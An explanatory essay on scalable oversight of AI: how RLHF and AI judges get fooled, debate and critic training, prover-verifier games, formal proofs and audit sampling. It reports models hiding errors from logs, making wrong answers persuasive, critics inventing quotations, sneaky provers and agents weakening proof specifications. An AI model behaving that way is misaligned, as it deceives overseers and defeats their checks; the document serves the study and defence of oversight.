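Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, readers ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

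The evaluators had not become careless. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The trained programming model wrote code so hard to follow that evaluators relied on their own tests, which the code often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and the evaluator could easily see where it went wrong.

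When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. A method that examines a model's internal activity had almost perfectly detected faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with the flawed reward.

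It is less clear how much the time limits contributed, because all the evaluators had them and the task-specific reading reward imitated people who had judged without any limit. The models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder, had only 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and are several generations old. A more capable model can solve more problems honestly, so it has fewer wrong answers to defend, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch.

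### When the judge sees only part of the work

Wen and colleagues' evaluators could at least look at the whole answer. Someone who reviews an AI agent may see only a log or a summary of what it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in this situation. They assume that the person forms a belief about what probably happened and rates the work by its expected value under that belief. Training then maximises the apparent value of the work, which on average is

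apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

If training produces behaviour that looks better than the truly best behaviour but is worth less, then by the formula the person must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation, where the agent makes its results look better than they are, and the second overjustification, where the agent sacrifices real value to show how good its work is. They prove that at least one must occur whenever the best-looking behaviour differs from the truly best, provided that what the person sees has no random element.

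Overjustification can be harmful even though it gives the overseer more accurate information. Suppose a doctoral student meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could report on the week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan what to do next. If the student reports for the whole hour, the adviser gets a fuller picture, but there is no time left for planning.

This example of deceptive inflation is adapted from one by Lang and colleagues. An agent tries to install some software and a person reads the log. The installation succeeds 80% of the time, which is worth 5 points. A failure is worth −5 points if the log shows it and −10 if the agent hides the error message. When the log shows neither a success nor an error, the person thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, which would be worth 0. The person therefore values a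 silent log at −2 points on average.

| | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Hide errors | 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 |

Training favours hiding errors because this looks 0.6 points better to the person judging, even though it is actually 1 point worse. A more suspicious judge could prevent this. If they thought a silent log had more than a 50% chance of hiding a failure, they would rate it below an open admission.

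Suspicion doesn't always help, though. Suppose that a successful installation normally leaves no message, while a failure costs 1 point and always shows up. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success, but the person would rather not read it, and that costs 2 points. The results now depend on how likely the person thinks it is that silence means success:

| | True value | Apparent value if trust is 30% | Apparent value if trust is 60% |
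|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 3.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Install with a long log | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Don't install | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The agent learns to produce long logs if the person judging it is distrustful, and to do nothing if that person is trusting. No level of trust makes the quiet installation look best, even though it is worth the most, because doing nothing leaves the same silent log as a quiet success and can never lead to a visible failure.

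The model assumes that the person's beliefs stay fixed, whereas a real reviewer who discovered a hidden error would probably become more suspicious. Lang and colleagues also show that the problem disappears if the person knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly, which they call unrealistic. A more practical remedy is a training method that accounts for what the person could and couldn't see. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the corrected method found it in three, one of those times by luck. But developers would have to know what the person believed. And if the person can't tell two outcomes apart, developers may not be able to tell from the ratings which one the person prefers.

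### Giving an AI judge a critic

An opponent that can see the hidden error might solve the problem, since it would have a reason to point the error out. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using a weaker AI model in place of the scarce human judge. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model's verdicts provide the reward.

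Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why developers need such judges in a blog post with the same title. An attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Training requires a score for every attempt. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current models to judge the next generation, while people design the rules and audit the results.

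In the experiment, one model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both sides. As Alice, it solved competition mathematics problems, and as Bob, it criticised her solutions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. For each attempt, it read the solution and the critique and decided whether Alice's final answer was right, repeating this eight times. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. Debate training did not use the known correct answers, which were kept for measuring the results. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

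| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. Without a critic, Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell while her reward kept rising, as in the made-up model with persuasive answers. With a critic, her accuracy stayed close to its peak, and the judge could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. This stability is more useful than the narrower gap because, on a task without known answers, a developer could not tell when accuracy had peaked and so would not know when to stop training.

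Without a critic, Alice learned to add comments that imitated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of her answers contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did at 60%. Her answers in effect made the judge hurry, and its written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

These results come from only eight training runs: three with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that the critic raised peak accuracy, but say this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The model also learned more slowly in the debate runs, which used a quarter of the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) and only half of each batch to train Alice to solve problems. Slower learning may explain some of the stability,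 but does not easily explain the higher peak.

### Keeping the critic short

Debate worked only after the researchers limited what Bob could write. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long ones. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably the normal result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

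A critic that always convinces the judge to reject the answer is useless for training. Suppose a judge approves 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Training can use this 50-point difference to encourage right answers. If an overwhelming critic lowers these rates to 5% and 3%, the difference is only 2 points, which chance can easily hide.

Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse. A person could read a 150-word critique in 36 seconds, so the limit would also suit a human judge with little time. But it may keep Bob from explaining errors that take more than 150 words to explain.

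Even short critiques were often poor. Bob pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters to demand a verdict against her. The standard instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, which he often did early in training but rarely did later, because his reward depended only on Alice losing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from Bob, because developers would discard him after training and use only Alice's first answers. They are less comfortable that he was fooling the judge.

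Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, which resembles putting a person under time pressure. Without a critic, Alice learned to fool this judge sooner than the normal one. Adding a critic helped, and letting Alice reply to the critic helped more, although the reply did not help the normal judge. With both, Alice became nearly as accurate as she had with the normal judge and a critic alone. But the arguments got worse, with Bob inventing quotations and Alice answering with capital letters and accusations.

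Some simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and picked the better one, she learned to fool it faster. Asking her to write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than having no critic.

In another test, the researchers rewarded Bob for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. He improved only slowly, even though a separate run showed he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The hard part seems to be convincing this judge of the truth, so a more knowledgeable critic might not help much.

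### Critics that the judge believes too easily

Earlier attempts to train debaters had found no significant improvement, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported success. Its debaters argued for assigned answers to reading questions, whereas Alice chose her own.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like Kenton's at about the same time, but their judge became less reliable. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, Alice's counterpart became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues point to differences in the set-up. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve before training, and restricted the model's private reasoning to make room for improvement. In both experiments, critics attacked correct answers when rewarded for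 it, and the system giving the answers improved anyway, at least for a while.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured how well a weaker model can label a stronger model's answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles as right or wrong. They did not use the labels for training. They compared open consultancy, which has no opponent, with a form of debate in which a critic could agree or disagree with the stronger model's answer.

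Debate improved the labels in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The improvement was 7 to 16 points on a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. In the three pairs that improved, the false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and judges rejected about as many right answers as before. Reducing false acceptances is more valuable for training than reducing false rejections, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the system to produce more like it.

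In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had written. A person in a hurry could easily do the same. Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pair, so the experiment can't show which one matters more.

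In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues add mathematics problems and conclude that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability. Kenton's weakened judge did benefit from debate, but that result came from training, which gave the critic many chances to learn what would persuade the judge.

Elasky and colleagues also found that nearly all the benefit came from the first critique. In the successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with or without further replies 94 to 99% of the time. One independent critique may therefore be enough for an overseer with little time, when the judge is reasonably capable. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge will check the critic's claims.

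### How far a judge can fall behind

AI systems keep improving, so a critic that makes up for a weak judge today may not be enough later. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the gap grows. They treat oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent who tries to get past it, and rate both players with the Elo system from chess. A guard whose rating in the game is D points below the opponent's wins with probability

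1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

At a gap of 400 points the guard wins about 9% of the time, and at 800 points about 1%. But a model's general ability doesn't translate directly into skill at a particular game, so Engels and colleagues had language models of different strengths play four games. In the debate game, the guard is the judge. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious flaw in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the guard in general ability:

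| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to work, so a chain of four that each work 85% of the time succeeds only 52% of the time. The success rates fall further as the strongest system improves.

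Debate did best because more capable judges were harder to fool, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. But these debaters weren't trained against the judge, and Kenton's Bob shows how much such training can change the result. The other games are also rough substitutes for real oversight. People could often spot the hidden flaws easily, and a model that writes a good escape story may not be able to escape. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from the same kind of quick human comparison that produced more persuasive wrong answers in Wen's study.

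If the gap in ability between a judge and the system it trains matters most, a developer could protect the judge by keeping it close to that system or ahead of it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether the gap or the judge's own ability matters more. The October study trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve school mathematics problems, and paired them with eight judges in 12 combinations. The judges answered yes or no without any reasoning, much like a person who only glances at a solution. In 11 combinations the judge was at least as large as the trained model, so the gap was usually in the judge's favor.

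A larger lead did not delay the hacking. In one comparison that Wang planned in advance, a 3-billion-parameter judge with a large lead over the smaller model was fooled by wrong answers 3.5 times sooner than a 7-billion-parameter judge with a smaller lead over the larger model. A second planned comparison had a result in the same direction, but 12 combinations were too few to establish what determines the pace of the hacking.

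The amount of hacking was more clearly related to the judge's ability. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training later accepted fewer of the wrong answers they would once have rejected (rank correlation −0.69, 95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). Only one judge was smaller than the model it trained, and it solved about as many problems as that model. The study therefore can't show what happens when the judge is clearly weaker, which is the case Kenton and Engels were interested in.

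None of the 12 combinations raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points. When the 3-billion-parameter judge trained the smaller model, the judge's approval rate on new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's approval raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but had no clear effect on the smaller one. Many of the errors the judges accepted were simple. In one case, the larger model correctly worked out that it had to add 5, 8 and 28 but gave the total as 31, and the 7-billion-parameter judge approved the answer.

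Judges of similar size also differed widely. Wang trained the smaller model against three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different developer. Training closed 37% of the gap between the starting false acceptance rate and 100% with one judge, 67% with another and 85% with the third. Wang also looked for a measurement that would predict such differences before training, but a blind test on three new judges was inconclusive. For now, a developer would have to keep checking the judge on problems with known answers during training.

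## Work produced in a form that is easy to check

Besides using a critic to point out errors, an overseer can save time by requiring the agent to show that its work is right. The overseer asks for clear reasoning or a proof and rejects anything that comes without it. Most of the work then falls on the agent, which has far more time. This approach depends on legibility, meaning how easily and reliably a given checker can tell whether a piece of work is right. A page of code, for example, may be legible to a programmer but not to the programmer's manager.

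### Completeness and soundness

A check is complete if it accepts correct work and sound if it rejects incorrect work. Approving everything is perfectly complete but not at all sound, and rejecting everything is the opposite. The false acceptance rate measures how far a check falls short of soundness.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied both ideas to language models at OpenAI. They call the system that does the work the prover, and the judge the verifier. Let c(x, z) be 1 if z is a right solution to problem x and 0 if it is wrong, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score for it, from 0 to 1. If h(x) is the solution that a helpful prover writes, the two conditions are:

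- Completeness: c(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1 for every problem x.
- Soundness: if c(x, z) = 0, then v(x, z) = 0, for every problem x and every solution z that any prover of the same kind could write.

Soundness is hard to achieve because it must hold even against provers that try to deceive the verifier. No person or language model achieves perfect soundness or completeness. Kirchner and colleagues therefore looked for a helpful prover that is usually right and usually convinces the verifier, and a verifier that rarely accepts wrong solutions from provers with limited training in fooling it.

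### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

The experiment used school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old. One model, the prover, played two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role it had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it had to write incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. The verifier was much smaller than the prover, and in the main run its initial training had used about a thousandth as much computation.

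In each round of training, the researchers first trained a fresh copy of the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones, using problems with known answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train a fresh copy of the prover against that verifier. In the first round, the solutions used to train the verifier came from the original prover. Later rounds mixed in solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, so the verifier learned from the tricks that had fooled earlier verifiers.

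The prover's reward depended on its role, on whether the answer was right, and on how the verifier's score compared with the average for several attempts at the same problem. With made-up scores, four attempts would earn the following:

| Attempt | Score relative to average | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong but convincing | +1 | −1 | +1 |
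| Right but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The penalty in the third row pushes the helpful prover to write clearly, because it applies to correct solutions that the verifier can't follow. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, which worked less well. They suspect the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise the style without checking the mathematics.

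In the early rounds, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as well as right ones, but it took longer each time. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the researchers attacked verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size with newly trained sneaky provers, none of the attacks worked after the first round.

The method failed when the verifier was too small or too large. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, the prover wrote nonsense. For example, when asked for the age of a girl's father, it answered 385 dollars instead of 45. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

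### Forty-five seconds per solution

The researchers then tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people in a hurry to check. They gave 75 people a strict limit of 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 verdicts. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. The researchers left out four people who did no better than chance, so an ordinary group of hurried reviewers might do slightly worse.

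People could reliably judge the prover's solutions before the researchers trained it only to get the right answer. This training made the prover much more accurate, but people judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately. The solutions grew longer and solved the same problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. People's accuracy fell most on the problems that the prover often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

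This can be reconciled with the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which rewarding true correctness made wrong answers less misleading. A reward for correctness encourages neither deception nor readable writing. Some of the errors in Kirchner's test may also have come from people rejecting correct solutions they could not follow, which would not raise the false acceptance rate.

Training against the small verifier worked better for the people checking, who became faster and more accurate over the rounds at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end they judged them about as well as they had judged the original prover's, although the new prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*,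 put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

At those rates, the more legible prover makes 40 mistakes in 100 problems and the other makes 20. The reviewer accepts fewer wrong answers from the more legible prover only if legibility cuts the false acceptance rate by more than half. A system that is easier to check can therefore leave an overseer with more wrong answers.

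It is also uncertain how well the training protects people from deliberate deception. The main test's results cover only solutions from provers that were not trying to deceive anyone. The paper's abstract reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, but this comes from an earlier pilot that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten people judged solutions with a one-minute limit over about a month, always seeing those from earlier training rounds first. Practice should have made them better, but fatigue could have made them worse regardless of the solutions. GPT-4's ratings of small portions of the sneaky solutions provide separate evidence that the deceptions became subtler. In later rounds, the average portion became more valid while the worst portion stayed very poor, which suggests that the errors became fewer and more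 isolated.

The method also needs problems with known answers to train the verifier and to reward the prover. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model might learn to write legibly on such problems and then do so on other problems, but they trained on only one kind of problem and did not test this.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that developers might avoid the tax by letting one model solve the problem however works best and training another to turn the result into a readable argument. Kim and Lee, at KAIST, built such a system. They first trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them, without changing their answers. A sneaky translator received the right answer and had to argue convincingly for a wrong one.

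Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. Kirchner's version requires the prover to solve every problem, whereas Kim and Lee's requires only that the verifier accept the prover's right answers. A system that solves 57 of 100 problems could meet the new definition if the verifier accepts all 57 answers. An overseer could safely rely on that system if the verifier also rejects the other 43.

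The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 new problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. A single model that Kim and Lee trained with a method like Kirchner's got only 22.3%. Some of that gap may have another cause. The single model had no chance to reason before writing its solution, and Kim and Lee name this as a possible main reason for the loss of accuracy.

The final accuracy could hardly fall, because training rewarded the translator for preserving the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee did not test the harder question of whether people can check the translations more easily. They observed that the translations became shorter and better organised, but a tidy explanation of a wrong answer could also be more persuasive than a messy one. The training penalised translations that made the solver's wrong answers especially convincing to the verifier, but only an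 experiment with people could show whether that is enough.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics and parts of software, an overseer can replace the fallible verifier with an ordinary program. Lean and Rocq are languages for writing statements and proofs so precisely that a small program can check whether every step follows from fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the system will have to try again. Such a checker is close to perfectly sound, however capable or dishonest the prover is. Completeness is harder, since the checker can't accept a true statement until someone finds a proof of it.

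A person then needs to read only the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof is 13 million lines long and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each line had ten words, a reviewer who reads 90,000 words a day would need about four years to read it once.

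Programs can also have proofs, but until recently writing them took too much skilled work for most projects. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers verified in 2009. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), this took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, which Anthropic and a company called Theorem announced in October 2026. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library large numbers of varied inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. A fuzz test can't try every possible input, because there are about 10²⁴ inputs of ten bytes alone, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about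 38 billion years to get through them. Claude instead had to prove that the test program would finish normally on every input below a size limit.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and sets out what the proofs cover. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, adds some of the risks that remain. Together they imply these limits:

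| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| 239 test programs | Parts of the libraries that those programs never use |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks | Wrong results that trigger none of these |
| Programs that do one thing at a time and contain all their code in one file | Programs that run several tasks at once or load code from other files |
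| A mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with fixed memory | Other processors, and hardware that behaves differently from the model |

The proofs for 123 libraries took a few weeks, while the proof for seL4, a single operating system core, took 20 person-years, but the two efforts did not prove the same thing. The seL4 proof established that the code does what a detailed specification requires. Most of the new proofs establish only that test programs don't fail in certain ways. Claude also proved one result closer to seL4's, that the Linux version of a compression method called zlib follows its published standard.

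Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V processors. But *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports the first published proof to cover the whole run of an x86 Linux program.

Asking for a proof can also reveal errors that a review would miss, because the proof can't succeed until someone fixes them. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had not caught. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* also reports that proof work on critical parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed in an intensive review. The proof applies only to the repaired program, though, so users of the old version gain nothing until they update.

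### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A specification is the statement about a program that a proof establishes. The checker can't test whether the specification matches what people want. Suppose a company asks an AI agent for a program that sorts a list of payments from smallest to largest, with a proof that it works. The specification is that no payment in the output is larger than the next one. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The proof takes one line, since an empty list has no two payments in the wrong order.

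Adding further requirements rules out more of the bad programs:

| Specification | Bad program that meets it | Output for $30, $10, $30 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return an empty list | Nothing |
| The output is in order and includes every amount in the input | Remove repeated amounts | $10, $30 |
| The output is in order and includes every amount as often as the input does | None that returns a wrong list | $10, $30, $30 |

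The second program leaves someone who is owed $30 unpaid, despite a valid proof. The third specification is enough to guarantee the right list, but it doesn't limit how long the program takes to produce it.

Assumptions can cause the same problem. If the proof assumes that no two payments are equal, the program that removes repeats meets even the third specification. So an overseer has to read the assumptions as carefully as the conclusion. The Ethereum Foundation lists both among the things people still have to trust after a machine-checked proof about part of a cryptographic system, along with the tools that convert the original code into a form that Lean can use.

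An agent rewarded for finished proofs has a reason to make the statement easier to prove, which would be a form of reward hacking. When Axiom used AI agents to verify parts of another cryptographic system, it added an automatic check that the agents had proved the theorem it gave them, unaltered. The check catches changes to the specification but doesn't fix flaws that were already in it.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that now that proofs are easy to produce, the bottleneck is writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this work being difficult, but the no-crash proofs support their point. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely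 cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a payment program may send money to the wrong account without ever crashing.

Anthropic and Theorem dealt with the shortage of specifications by holding all 239 test programs to one simple requirement, that the program must not crash. A person can read that requirement once, much as reviewers at Meta approve a rewriting rule once instead of approving each change it makes. But someone still has to check whether each test program uses the important parts of the library.

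Many programs have no precise specification. Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that Python is in practice whatever its main implementation, CPython, does. Their AI agents copied 4,071 of CPython's functions into Lean and proved theorems about the copies. The agents tested each copy against CPython on tens of thousands of inputs, but they did not prove that the two always match. The work still produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

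The Anthropic project faced the same difficulty when Claude wrote a new program for running a subset of Python, with a proof that the program follows a formal description of the language. According to OpenNET, the new program and CPython gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random test programs. The roughly 850 differences were all in known unusual cases. The proof could not have revealed them, because it shows only that the new program follows the formal description.

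Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about these methods but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified". The phrase is useful to an overseer with little time only if the specification is attached, and many overseers lack the expertise to read one. A director who can't read Lean has to rely on someone else's account of what the proof establishes.

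### Work that has no such form

Much of the work that overseers most want to check has no known answers to train a verifier on and no statement that anyone could prove. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't justify in words. Strategy is also hard to check, because a company may not know for years whether a new factory was a good idea, and it never learns what would have happened if it had spent the money on something else.

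Only some parts of research produce work in a checkable form. Lean can be used to confirm a theorem, but not to judge whether it is worth proving. Claude did not have to choose Fermat's statement, because mathematicians had cared about it for centuries. An agent that chooses its own questions could produce thousands of valid proofs that nobody needs, and it would take someone who knows the field to recognise this.

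In open-ended writing, the most serious fault may be something the writer left out. A briefing can contain only true sentences and accurate quotations and still omit the strongest objection to its conclusion. Clear writing helps a reader follow the argument but doesn't reveal what is missing from it. Training a model to write briefings that a small verifier rates as convincing might therefore make them easier to follow while leaving the same omissions.

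An overseer can ask the agent to separate what it can prove from what it has to assume. Suppose an agent recommends a factory that costs 10 million dollars and expects it to earn 1.5 million a year for eight years, or 12 million in total. A program can check the arithmetic, and links to the contracts can confirm the cost. But if earnings fall by 10% a year after the first, the total is only about 8.5 million and the factory loses money. No proof can settle which forecast is right. If the agent puts the earnings forecast on the first page and shows how far it could fall before the factory stops paying for itself, a director with only five minutes can use all of that time to judge the forecast.

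## Checking a sample of the work

When work can't be put in a form that is quick to check, an overseer can still audit it, which means examining a few pieces thoroughly. Suppose a reviewer has 20 hours for 1,000 reports. The reviewer could spend 72 seconds on each report, or pick 60 at random and spend 20 minutes on each of those.

Auditing a sample does not necessarily catch more errors than glancing at every report. Suppose ten of the reports contain a serious error. If a glance catches 10% of errors, glancing at every report finds one of the ten on average. If an audit catches 70%, the 60 audits find only 0.4, because 94% of the reports stay unopened. The audits find more only if a glance catches less than about 4% of errors. A glance as short as the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each claim may well catch less than that.

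Audits are useful mainly for what they reveal about the items nobody opened. If 300 random audits find 15 faulty items, then about 5% of all items have faults that an audit can detect, give or take 2.5 percentage points. That margin is practically the same whether the agents produced 10,000 items or 10 million, so the reviewer doesn't need more hours as output grows. Audits can also change how an agent works if it knows the overseer might pick any item.

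### What an audit can deter

Suppose an agent gains g by cheating on one item. The overseer audits a share q of items at random, an audit detects the cheating with probability d, and an agent who is caught loses L, which includes any gain it has to give back. Cheating then costs the agent q × d × L on average, so it does not pay if

q × d × L ≥ g.

If the overseer audits 2% of items and detects 70% of the cheating in them, the agent has a 1.4% chance of getting caught. To deter cheating, the loss from getting caught must be about 71 times the gain from cheating. A tiler who saves $500 by leaving out the waterproof layer behind a shower would have to lose about $36,000, which is more than most bathrooms cost and perhaps more than the tiler has. If the tiler can lose at most $5,000, the overseer has to open up about one wall in seven.

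Even with perfect detection, the loss would still have to be 50 times the gain. Detection can also be much worse than 70%, since auditors miss things, and auditors paid by the firm they audit may prefer not to find them. The condition assumes that the agent knows the odds and weighs them, so it doesn't apply to honest mistakes.

### What an audit can find

Audits can discover honest mistakes, though. If a fault is present in a share f of items, each random audit has an f × d chance of finding it. The chance that n audits find it at least once is

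1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ.

With d at 70%, the results are:

| Share of items with the fault | Chance that 300 audits find it | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 88% | about 430 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19% | about 4,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | about 428,000 |

At 20 minutes each, 428,000 audits would take one reviewer about 95 years, working six hours a day and 250 days a year. More careful audits would hardly help, because even perfect detection would raise the 0.2% only to 0.3%. A clean result also doesn't rule out many faults. If 14,000 of a million items (1.4%) had a fault, 300 audits would catch none of them about one time in twenty.

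Sampling can still help to prevent a rare disaster if a more common failure has to happen first. Suppose an AI agent permanently destroys a customer's data in 1 job out of 100,000, but only when it has skipped the backup, which it does in 1 job out of 100. An audit of 300 jobs will almost certainly miss the disaster but will probably find at least one skipped backup. If the disaster has no such precursor, the overseer needs a safeguard that applies to every job, or tests that recreate the dangerous conditions, which require some idea of what those conditions are.

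### Auditing every village road

Economists have long argued that monitoring and punishment together can control corruption. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly selected 283 of the villages, and they learned before construction began that auditors would certainly check their projects.

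To measure how much money went missing, engineers dug holes in the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the roads contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village had reported. In villages without the extra audits, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing. The certainty of an audit lowered this by about 8 percentage points. The estimates of missing spending depend on assumptions about how much material builders normally lose, so the difference between the two groups of villages is more reliable than the estimate for either group.

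The effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit, because the engineers did their survey before the final round of audits. The effect was also no larger in villages that had already been audited during construction than in villages still waiting for their first audit.

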